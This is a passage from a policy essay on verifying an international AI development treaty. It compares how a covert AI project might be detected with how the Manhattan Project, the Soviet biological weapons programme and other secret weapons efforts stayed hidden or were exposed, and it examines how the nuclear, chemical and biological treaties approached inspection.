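Automated research also creates unusually complete records. Scher notes that human researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail that investigators with a search warrant could find. AI agents work through text and code, so a project that stored their output would have a record of nearly every instruction, failed experiment and result. Scher proposes that software screen the code, experiment logs and research documents of declared laboratories and pass on only the findings relevant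 to compliance. This would protect trade secrets and let a small inspectorate examine far more work than people could read. A covert project could restrict access to its records or keep fewer of them, though that would make its own research harder to check.

Such records could make a single whistleblower more convincing. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* warns that the public might dismiss an employee's claims about astonishing AI as hype. A reader who replied to the essay suggested that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research by itself or a large body of internal correspondence. Fewer people could provide that proof once an automated project had lost most of its research staff, but one of them might be able to reveal the work of thousands of AI systems doing research.

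The remaining trail comes from access to a capable model. Scher argues that, under most forms of agreement, a covert project would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable AI system to automate research. A project that used a closed model through its developer's service would leave account details and prompts on the developer's machines. One that stole the weights might leave evidence of the theft, but Scher doubts that companies' security would withstand a well-resourced state. If the developer had trained the model on its internal code and records, the stolen weights might also contain some of the knowledge that a government would otherwise have to recruit people to obtain.

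Downloading an open-weight model leaves almost no useful evidence, because so many people do it for legitimate reasons. Scher therefore suggests preventing the development of models that can automate AI research, for example by limiting code to 5 per cent of training data and requiring low scores on tests of research ability. But nobody can yet reliably show by testing that a model lacks an ability. Access to the best systems still makes a difference, as the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and the other agents in Singularity-Bench suggests. However, open-weight models have been only months behind closed ones, and an agreement could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

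## How large past secret weapons programmes were and how they came to light

Governments have hidden weapons programmes much larger than any AI laboratory, sometimes for years. The best documented are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, and the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s and 1980s, which broke an international treaty. The staff totals usually quoted for them, in the tens or hundreds of thousands, are weak evidence that so many people can keep a secret, because most of the staff built plants, ran machines or did office work, and few knew what they were helping to make.

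### The Manhattan Project's workforce

The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took his figures from a once-secret personnel report. Employment peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944, 22 months after the bomb had been little more than a theory. By the end of 1946 the project's contractors had made about 610,000 hires, nearly five times the peak workforce, because people kept leaving. Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, lost about a fifth of its construction workers every month, and Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, lost about 17 per cent. Wellerstein estimates that some 485,000 people worked to make the bombs used in August 1945, though he concedes that the records may count someone who was hired twice as two people.

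Most of these workers built or operated the plants. Wellerstein's chart shows a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, or less than 2 per cent of the peak workforce. The chart sorts people by site rather than profession, so it doesn't show how many were scientists. Some of the Los Alamos staff were mechanics and clerks, and other physicists worked in Chicago and New York. The chart also covers only contractors' employees, so it probably leaves out the soldiers whom the army sent to Los Alamos as technicians. This evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate of a few thousand scientific staff.

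Fewer still knew the purpose of the work. PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* quotes a 1945 Life magazine estimate that perhaps a thousand people knew the project involved atoms and no more than a few dozen knew its full meaning. The few dozen must have been people who understood the project as a whole, because many more at Los Alamos knew they were working on a bomb. Managers kept the rest ignorant through compartmentalisation, which meant telling people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. The rule also applied to many elite scientists, as Shapin explains in *Loose Talk*. The physicist Henry Smyth joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself, because he ran two divisions.

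### Rumours, missing papers and spies

Even people who knew very little about the Manhattan Project talked about it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks of secret information, most of them careless talk. When several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

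The Manhattan Project's most serious press leak came in March 1944, when a Cleveland newspaper columnist published an article about a closed city at Los Alamos after a holiday in New Mexico. He named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its scientific head and mentioned reports of huge explosions. But he didn't know what the city was for, and local people had told him it was making chemical weapons or a beam to stop German aircraft engines. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, finds no sign that Germany or Japan made much use of the story, and thinks the project's secrecy depended partly on luck.

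So the large workforce could reveal where a secret programme was without revealing its purpose. This was little use to Germany, which could not ask to inspect the site. A treaty inspector might be able to, in which case a rumour about a guarded site with unusual construction would be a useful lead even if everyone who repeated it was wrong about the site's purpose.

The Soviet Union learned of the bomb before most of this workforce existed. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, date the first intelligence reports of large British and American efforts to shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. There were no plants yet, so the reports could not have come from construction workers' gossip about them.

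The absence of published research was another clue. By 1940, groups of physicists had begun to hold back papers on nuclear chain reactions, and the editors of Physical Review, a leading American journal, withheld relevant studies until 1946 (APS News, 2024). In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He had helped to discover a form of uranium fission, so he knew what research to expect in them. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

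It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The army released Flerov for nuclear research in 1943, after spies had confirmed the Western project. Flerov, an expert, had inferred the project from the silence, but the Soviet government already had better evidence. The silence was noticeable only because physicists had published freely until then, which the leading AI companies no longer do.

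The detailed designs came from people inside Los Alamos. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) lists four known wartime spies there: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Fuchs, a theoretical physicist, was almost certainly the most useful, because he had played a major part in developing the implosion bomb and knew as much about it as anyone. Seborer, an army technician, worked on the bomb's firing circuit and had only limited knowledge of the rest.

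All four spies had ordinary jobs on the Manhattan Project. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) calls such spies volunteers and says ideology motivated Fuchs. Hall was 19 when he decided to help the Soviet Union. Security officers at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but caught none of the four. One counterintelligence agent on the wider project worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects. A page from the project's own history, in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014), shows that officials in 1944 still believed they had prevented any substantial loss of information.

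The Americans took years to discover the extent of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. The FBI identified Seborer through an informant in 1955, but by then he had moved to the Soviet Union, and the public did not learn his name until 2019. American codebreakers also exposed several spies by reading Soviet messages, work that remained secret until 1995, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. A government running a covert project may therefore not know that a rival has found it.

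### The size of the Soviet biological programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer parallel to a covert AI project, because it operated in peacetime and in breach of a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing and producing biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, while it was negotiating the ban. Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines, did much of the new work.

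The highest staff figures come from Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives his total as about 70,000 scientists and technicians. Some 40,000 worked for Biopreparat, about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers. The Ministry of Defence employed roughly 15,000 people at its own institutes, and the Ministry of Agriculture employed about 10,000 to work on weapons against crops and livestock. The article describes all 10,000 as scientists, which is hard to believe because they would outnumber the scientists and engineers at the much larger Biopreparat.

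Lower estimates put the total at little more than half of Alibek's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* gives 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, plus about 10,000 in Ministry of Defence laboratories, for a total of 35,000 to 42,000. The estimates probably differ partly because they include different sites. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities. Some of Biopreparat's sites were only workshops or garages. The Federation's page also cites an estimate of more than 40,000 workers, 9,000 of them scientists, but these numbers look like a repeat of Alibek's figures for Biopreparat rather than independent support.

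Far fewer people were specialists, whichever of these counts is used. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 were experts on deadly pathogens. These experts are probably the closest equivalent to the researchers a frontier AI project depends on. Many of the other scientists and engineers developed equipment, tested products or prepared factories for wartime production.

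### How the programme stayed hidden

Biopreparat gave its staff and neighbours three different explanations for the same work, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). The public story was that an institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15 per cent of the work. People with a higher clearance learned that the institute also did secret research on defence against biological attack. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that it was developing weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance, or about one in 140.

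Zilinskas (2006) concludes in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. Igor Domaradskij, who worked in Biopreparat, thought that anyone but a child would have understood it. Both may be partly right, since a virologist who spent years making a disease harder to treat could hardly have thought the work was for a vaccine, but a technician who ran a fermenter might have.

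The people who guessed had little reason or opportunity to speak out. Each institute had two KGB departments that controlled its documents and communications. Officials told scientists that the United States was doing the same thing, so the scientists could see their work as national defence. Newspapers announced that the treaty had taken effect but did not print the articles that banned the weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so foreigners had no right to visit the institutes or question their staff.

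Western intelligence on Soviet biological weapons had been weak for decades. In 1938 a Soviet minister said in a speech that the country was ready to use them if attacked, which annoyed his colleagues. During the war, German officers interviewed captured soldiers who had worked at military sites and drew up a list of suspected institutes. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), much of this information was worthwhile, though some was wrong. One institute listed as near Moscow was in Saratov, about 750 kilometres away. Ordinary staff could help map the programme, but interviewers needed access to a great many of them.

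After the war, Western agencies had no such access and relied mostly on photographs and guesswork. An American spy plane photographed the test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea in 1959. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* describes a 1965 CIA study that drew partly on that flight. The CIA noted that people seemed to live downwind of the site and that there was little sign of biological weapons generally, and suggested that the Soviet Union might have no offensive programme. In fact, the Soviet military tested several diseases on the island.

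The Soviet programme could have come to light in 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government protested six or seven times over the following years but could not prove where the anthrax had come from. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, American intelligence was meagre and often of doubtful value in the 1970s and only slightly better in the 1980s. Western governments had also cut the number of people working on the subject after the United States gave up its own biological weapons, so fewer experts were left to interpret the evidence.

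### What one defector changed

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who headed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris during a visit to France. Within hours British officials had checked his identity and flown him to England. He told them the Soviet biological weapons programme was ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated.

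Pasechnik mattered so much because he could explain what the buildings were for. A fermenter that grows anthrax for a vaccine looks much the same from outside as one that grows it for a bomb, and satellite images do not show a scientist's instructions. As a director, he also knew the organisation better than most staff. Compartmentalisation worked less well at his level because senior scientists talked to each other. Pasechnik had never read the memorandum that helped launch the new programme, but friends in the Academy of Sciences had told him what was in it. Zilinskas found that Biopreparat scientists had learned much of what they knew about the military side from Ministry of Defence colleagues, while working together or in casual conversation.

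His testimony did not end the programme. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. Documents that Hoffman published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show Soviet officials deciding to continue the cover-up. In August the Soviet foreign minister told his American counterpart that the country had no biological weapons. When Alibek delivered the official reply to the protest, a deputy foreign minister told him he knew that nothing in the reply was true. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which British and American leaders or officials pressed Moscow to close the programme.

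The pressure got Western experts into some Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and they left more suspicious than before. A single well-placed witness had been enough to convince two governments, but Russia admitted the violation only in 1992, more than two years later and after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Alibek defected that autumn and, as he writes in *Biohazard*, gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme.

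### Two much smaller programmes

South Africa built six nuclear bombs with a far smaller staff. The workshop that designed and assembled them had about 100 employees in the early 1980s, of whom about 40 worked directly on the weapons. By 1989 it had about 300, and about half did weapons work. These figures leave out the plants that enriched the uranium, which needed many more people. A Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977. South Africa gave up the site under international pressure but continued to build bombs. The world learned how many it had made only in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had dismantled them.

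Iraq restarted its biological weapons work in the mid-1980s with a research team of about ten, and later added factories and more staff. By the end of 1990 it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. United Nations inspectors entered the country after the 1991 Gulf War but took four years to uncover the programme. Their best clue was that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had filled weapons with the agents.

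Investigators first detected one programme by finding a test site and the other by noticing suspicious purchases, not through a scientist. In both cases, they heard a full account from someone senior only later. For a covert AI project, the equivalent of the test site or the purchases would be a data centre or a shipment of chips.

### Comparing like with like

AI researchers correspond to the scientists in these programmes, and the people who make chips and build and run data centres correspond to Oak Ridge's builders and operators. The table lists these groups separately, with a dash where there is no figure to compare.

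| Group | Manhattan Project | Soviet biological programme | South African bomb workshop, 1989 | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone employed at the peak | 125,310 | 35,000 to 70,000 | About 300 | Researchers and all the labour behind their chips and data centres |
| Builders, operators and support staff | Roughly 120,000 | About 31,000 at Biopreparat | About 150 | Chip makers, construction crews, data-centre staff |
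| People doing the scientific or weapons work | A couple of thousand at Los Alamos | About 9,000 at Biopreparat | About 150 | AI researchers and engineers |
| People with the full picture | A few dozen, by Life's estimate | 30 of 4,200 at Vector | — | Those who know that the project breaks the treaty |

The Los Alamos figure includes support staff and leaves out scientists elsewhere, and the Life and Biopreparat figures define knowing the full picture differently. Even so, there were far fewer weapons scientists than the usual totals suggest. A covert AI project with 150 experienced people would have about as many specialists as the South African workshop. The Manhattan Project's half a million workers are therefore the wrong comparison for judging whether such a project could stay secret or would be bound to leak.

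A covert AI project would also need less new construction. The Manhattan Project had to build its own factories because nobody else made enriched uranium or plutonium. A government can buy AI chips from a commercial industry whose workers have no reason to question one more order. It could put the chips in a data centre that also serves ordinary customers, much as Biopreparat mixed weapons research with real medical work.

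### Size was a poor guide to secrecy

The likelihood of discovery did not rise by the same amount with each extra employee. The Soviet biological programme had tens of thousands of staff, yet its true scale stayed hidden for about 18 years, and it did not come to light long before the much smaller South African programme. Soviet intelligence learned of the Western bomb effort while very few people were working on it.

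The difference seems to have depended more on who the staff were and whom they could reach. The Manhattan Project recruited scientists from several countries and political backgrounds. Some sympathised with the Soviet Union, and a courier could travel to meet them. Soviet biologists lived under close surveillance and seldom met foreigners. Pasechnik defected on a trip abroad, and travel curbs like China's would make such opportunities rarer.

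The best witnesses were also specialists. Fuchs and Pasechnik each revealed far more than thousands of construction workers could have, which gives a verifier a reason to concentrate on senior researchers. But a careful government can limit how many people know that much. The 30 people at Vector with the highest clearance were probably the ones the KGB trusted most, and a verifier could not have identified them from a list of virologists.

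Human sources can also report a programme that does not exist. After the United States ended its biological weapons programme in November 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to persuade Soviet intelligence that the programme had secretly continued. They stopped in 1971, when other parts of the government found out. Leitenberg does not think the deception affected the Soviet Union's decision to expand its own programme, but he finds that Soviet intelligence never worked out where the supposed American work was taking place. An informant's report of a secret AI project would also need checking, and it would be hard to disprove if the project was supposed to be small.

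### The programmes nobody found

These cases are a biased sample because they exclude any programme that stayed secret. They therefore make discovery look more certain than it is, though nobody can say by how much. They can also make discovery look faster, since a programme that will be discovered thirty years from now is not yet in the sample.

Even the famous cases are only partly known. Nearly everything known about the Soviet programme comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the Ministry of Defence had spoken truthfully about the military part, which he considered larger and more important, and Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme and several defected, yet a large part of it remained unexplained. Historians took more than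 seventy years to name the fourth spy at Los Alamos, and there may have been others.

Some discoveries are missing from the public record too. Britain kept Pasechnik's defection out of the newspapers until 1994, and governments may have found other programmes and dealt with them privately. If this happens often, the record makes discovery look rarer than it is. This could partly offset the missing programmes that were never discovered, but there is no way to tell which gap is larger.

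Small programmes are probably the most underrepresented in the historical record. A large programme leaves factories, archives and thousands of former employees for historians to find, while a team of a few dozen can destroy its papers and return to ordinary jobs. A covert AI project that started from an open-weight model would most resemble these small programmes, for which there is the least historical evidence.

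## How the spread of know-how shaped nuclear, chemical and biological treaties

Spies and defectors have exposed several secret weapons programmes, but governments have never made such people the main check on a weapons treaty. Negotiators of the nuclear and chemical rules knew that much of the relevant expertise had already spread, and they provided for inspectors to check materials and factories. Negotiators of the biological treaty had nothing comparable to check, and it has no inspectors.

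### What the Smyth Report gave away

Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the American government published an official history of the Manhattan Project, usually called the Smyth Report after the physicist who wrote it. Smyth defended its publication in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962). He wrote that before the project began, scientists already knew that neutrons could split uranium, that this released energy and more neutrons, and that an explosive chain reaction might follow. They also understood the principles behind every method the project later used to separate uranium isotopes. They did not know whether a practical bomb could be built, and Hiroshima showed that it could. Smyth thought that from then on, any large industrial country with good scientists and engineers could eventually build one.

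Security officials also wanted a report, but for the opposite reason. So many people had worked on the bomb that complete secrecy was impossible, and an official account would limit what they could say. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how officials cut Smyth's draft chapter on the laboratory. They kept the basic nuclear physics and removed the bomb's design, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, argued that an ordinary scientist could hardly do the metallurgy and chemistry without materials unavailable elsewhere. In effect, he separated what outsiders could work out from what people could learn only by handling plutonium. Groves also asked for more names in the report because he feared that scientists who felt overlooked might reveal secrets while claiming credit.

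### Why inspectors followed the uranium

In 1946, a State Department advisory board led by David Lilienthal considered how an international agreement could prevent nuclear war. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that the basic science was already known worldwide. The board thought the American monopoly rested on knowledge and physical facilities, and that this situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

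The board first considered letting nations run their own nuclear plants under inspection. One plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank as well as check accounts and instruments. Inspectors would especially need to check where scientists, many technologists and probably students worked. Some researchers now propose similar checks for AI, but the board concluded unanimously that a system relying on inspection alone offered no prospect of security.

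Many of the board's reasons concerned people. It expected citizens to resent foreigners questioning them about their work, in America as much as anywhere, and host nations to see every visit as a challenge to their good faith. The board also doubted that first-rate scientists would want a job that was mostly policing others. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind, and would then be unlikely to find a device that worked on a principle they didn't know. A treaty agency for AI would probably find it even harder to recruit leading researchers and keep their knowledge current, since companies pay them far more than governments do and methods change within months.

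The board thought control was feasible because every route to a bomb began with uranium, which occurs in high concentrations only in special geological conditions and at that time had few commercial uses. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* notes that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from clay or iron. The board wanted an international authority to own the mines and the dangerous plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that a mine opened by anyone else would then be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intentions. The authority would also do its own research, partly to attract scientists.

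The United States took a version of this to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, which failed. The focus on nuclear material survived in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations with measurements and surveillance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

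### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials had meanwhile tested whether newcomers could design a bomb from public sources alone. They named the experiment after the "Nth country", the next state that might acquire nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified documents about the experiment. In spring 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists had help with computing but could use only unclassified literature. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because its members' facial expressions might have given them hints.

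They finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory called the experiment a success, and its editor, James Frank, told Dobson that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, thinks the experiment is much weaker evidence than people usually suppose. Government reviewers have blacked out the passages that would show whether the design worked. In the remaining text, two Livermore critics report that their calculations disagreed with the newcomers' figures and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Frank himself doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The experiment shows that able newcomers could make substantial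 progress on a design using public sources, but not whether they could have produced a working bomb.

According to the documents, the imaginary country would also need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants to make 50 kilograms of plutonium, at a typical cost of $60 million. Running them would cost about $10 million a year, including 100 tons of uranium and the salaries of several hundred people. Three people in an office could design the weapon, but making its plutonium would require a hundred times as many people and a large amount of uranium, which inspectors could track. Dobson and Selden's tour of government agencies included the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but the focus on nuclear material was already twenty years old by then, so the experiment can't have been its origin.

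### Sites that nobody declared

Early IAEA safeguards focused on facilities that states had declared. Baker finds that they repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although every such weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. The most influential failure was in Iraq, which came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections.

In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. States that accept it must declare some sites that hold no nuclear material, and it makes it politically much easier for inspectors to visit a suspicious place. They must also describe certain research on nuclear fuel even if it uses no nuclear material, which is about as close as these safeguards come to verifying knowledge. Baker knows of no major failure under this stronger system, but it has had few hard tests because there have been only a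 few known attempts to cheat.

Human sources can help IAEA inspectors decide where to go. The IAEA has no spies, but national intelligence agencies can pass on what theirs have learned. Once on site, the inspectors look for material and equipment.

### Chemical weapons and an ordinary industry

When governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, modern gas warfare was nearly eighty years old, and any country with a substantial chemical industry had people who could make some form of poison gas. A list of everyone with the necessary skills would have included a large part of a civilian profession. Many of the materials also had civilian uses. Manufacturers use phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, to make plastics.

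The negotiators therefore defined chemical weapons by purpose and based verification largely on quantity. The convention bans any toxic chemical that a state doesn't intend for a permitted use. Inspectors can't see intentions, so the convention includes three lists of chemicals that states must declare. The first covers nerve agents and other substances with almost no civilian use, and a state may hold no more than a tonne of them in total for purposes such as medicine and protection. The third covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, including phosgene, and a plant has to declare them only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. Inspectors compare the declarations with the plant's records and equipment, and can take samples.

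Interviews help inspectors make sense of what they find. Inspectors may question a plant's staff to establish relevant facts, but representatives of the inspected state are present, and an employee who knew of a violation would take a great risk by mentioning it in front of them. Inspectors might still discover that a manager's account doesn't match the plant's pipework. The Scher draft has the same weakness because it would also let a researcher's government observe interviews, and AI inspectors may have no physical equipment to check the answers against.

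The convention's lists of chemicals can go out of date. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, the year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. They could already treat the attack as a violation because the general ban covers unlisted chemicals. An AI treaty would need a similar general rule behind its compute threshold, since better training methods would make the threshold obsolete much faster than the chemical lists. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site it suspects, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that a right that looks powerful in a treaty may be too politically awkward to use.

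### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The skills for growing dangerous microbes were also common in 1972, when governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaccine makers and medical laboratories needed the same skills and much of the same equipment. Knowing how much material a state held was far less useful than it was for chemical weapons, because microbes multiply. A state can grow a stockpile from a small sample, so even a perfect inventory would reveal little about what it could have in a few months.

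Politics also made it harder to include verification in the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspections, and the United States had already given up its biological weapons and doubted their military value. The convention lets a state that suspects a violation complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In 1995 member states of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol to add a verification system. The 2001 draft combined declarations by the most relevant facilities with routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that an approach that worked for other weapons did not suit biology. The United States thought the protocol would do little to show whether states were complying and would put the secrets of companies and biodefence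 laboratories at risk. Supporters thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder, but the talks collapsed and neither view was tested.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, wants a system with on-site inspections. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that inspections can damage a covert programme even if they don't catch it. Cases in Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo suggest that a coming inspection or police activity can make a programme stop work, move equipment or destroy documents and stocks. This disruption is particularly harmful to a programme whose product is alive. An AI project that had to move a large computing cluster would also lose time, but a few researchers working on algorithms would lose very little.

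### The argument that know-how spreads slowly

Some scholars think this overstates how far expertise had spread, because building a weapon takes more than published designs. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), point to the Soviet copy of the first American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union had measurements and a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, some of Europe's best physicists and Stalin's full support. The copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Much of the effort went into producing plutonium, but Soviet engineers also had to develop practical skills that no document could give them. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though several of its scientists had worked on it.

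*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, adds an American example. In 1952 the government opened Livermore as a second weapons laboratory and gave its designers access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two test devices fizzled, and one failed to knock down the tower it stood on. But the designers were deliberately trying something new, so their failure is better evidence of how hard it is to advance a field than of how hard it is to copy existing work.

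A Soviet anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples from the Russian institute that had developed the weapon. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, production still took five years. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and they then needed three more years to adapt the process to the site. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes individual skill from communal knowledge, which a team creates together and no member fully possesses. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, credits Kathleen Vogel, who has written a book on the subject, with identifying the importance of tacit knowledge for biological weapons.

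If skill belongs to people and teams, it can also disappear. Dennis reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that the country had only 50 designers of that standard at the height of the Cold War. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reported that, by 2005, everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus, according to the head of the US nuclear weapons agency. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that disarmament could partly uninvent the bomb if a generation passed without designers. Later experience is mixed. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that the laboratories trained new scientists without nuclear test explosions, using supercomputers and smaller experiments. But the laboratories had generous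 budgets and never stopped working, unlike a profession that a treaty had disbanded.

This suggests that the expert pool relevant to people-based verification would shrink during a long halt. AI teams that broke up would lose their communal knowledge first, and if a government reassembled some veterans ten years later, each might remember a different part of the work. Secrecy would slow them further. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) finds in *Barriers to bioweapons* that covert programmes suffer more from such problems because they must restrict the flow of knowledge.

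The main reply, from Dennis, is that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme but is unlikely to stop it. The Soviet Union still built a bomb, and Stepnogorsk still made anthrax. Programmes without experienced people fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, and other governments can use the extra time. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that a group prepared to take short cuts might assemble a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. Dennis adds that equipment gradually takes over work that once needed skill. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once worked only for a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

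The reply seems stronger for AI than for weapons. Bomb designers could test their ideas only occasionally, while someone training small models may get a result within hours and try again the same day. Anyone can also make an exact copy of an open-weight model, which is a finished product of its developers' skill, whereas the Stepnogorsk staff couldn't copy their product for years despite having samples and instructions. In AI, tacit knowledge probably protects only the newest methods and the largest clusters.

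### What each treaty checks

| Field | Know-how when governments wrote the rules | What inspectors check | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (1968, widened in 1997) | Basic physics public, practical skill in a few states | Uranium, plutonium and related plants | Informants may point to undeclared sites |
| Chemical (1993) | Common wherever there was a chemical industry | Listed chemicals, equipment and records | Staff interviews with the state present |
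| Biological (1972) | Common in medicine and industry | Nothing | No formal part |

In the two fields with inspectors, nuclear and chemical, people help to find or explain something physical. None of the treaties tracks everyone who could make the weapon. The spread of know-how explains that well, but it doesn't explain which treaties got inspectors, since chemical and biological skills were both common and only the chemical treaty got them. That depended more on whether there was a quantity worth measuring, and on timing, since governments signed the chemical convention after the Cold War ended.

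The closest thing to people-based verification in practice came from outside these treaties. In November 2002 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give inspectors the names of everyone who worked or had worked on its banned weapons programmes. It also allowed inspectors to interview these people in private and take them abroad with their families. The Council imposed these terms on a country that had lost one war and was facing another, which began four months later. The order shows that such powers are possible on paper, but the United States and China would be very unlikely to accept them on the same terms. Even in Iraq, the interviews supplemented searches of suspected sites.

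### Can chips take the place of uranium?

Current proposals for AI follow the nuclear pattern as far as they can. Under a proposal by Scher and colleagues, member countries would use their intelligence and law-enforcement agencies to locate existing AI chips, track newly made ones, and give inspectors access to check how the chips are used. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them.

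Chips meet the standards of Lilienthal's board for control in some ways. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, so the supply is at least as concentrated as that of uranium. Hidden chips also wear out and become outdated over several years, whereas plutonium remains usable for far longer. The Scher draft would make it a violation to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site, whatever they were computing, much as the board's plan would have made an unauthorized uranium mine a violation in itself. But uranium had few commercial uses at the time of the board's plan, whereas a chip treaty would start with millions of chips already in legitimate use by private owners.

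Baker thinks that states could make the main difficulties of verifying large training runs as manageable as those they have handled in nuclear arms control. They would first have to develop secure, affordable ways of inspecting chips without exposing the users' secrets. Baker also recommends setting up a limited system early, so that states could expand it quickly if the political will appeared. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. This assumes that ordinary computer chips can't be used to get round the rules, and it applies only to AI development that takes thousands of specialised chips.

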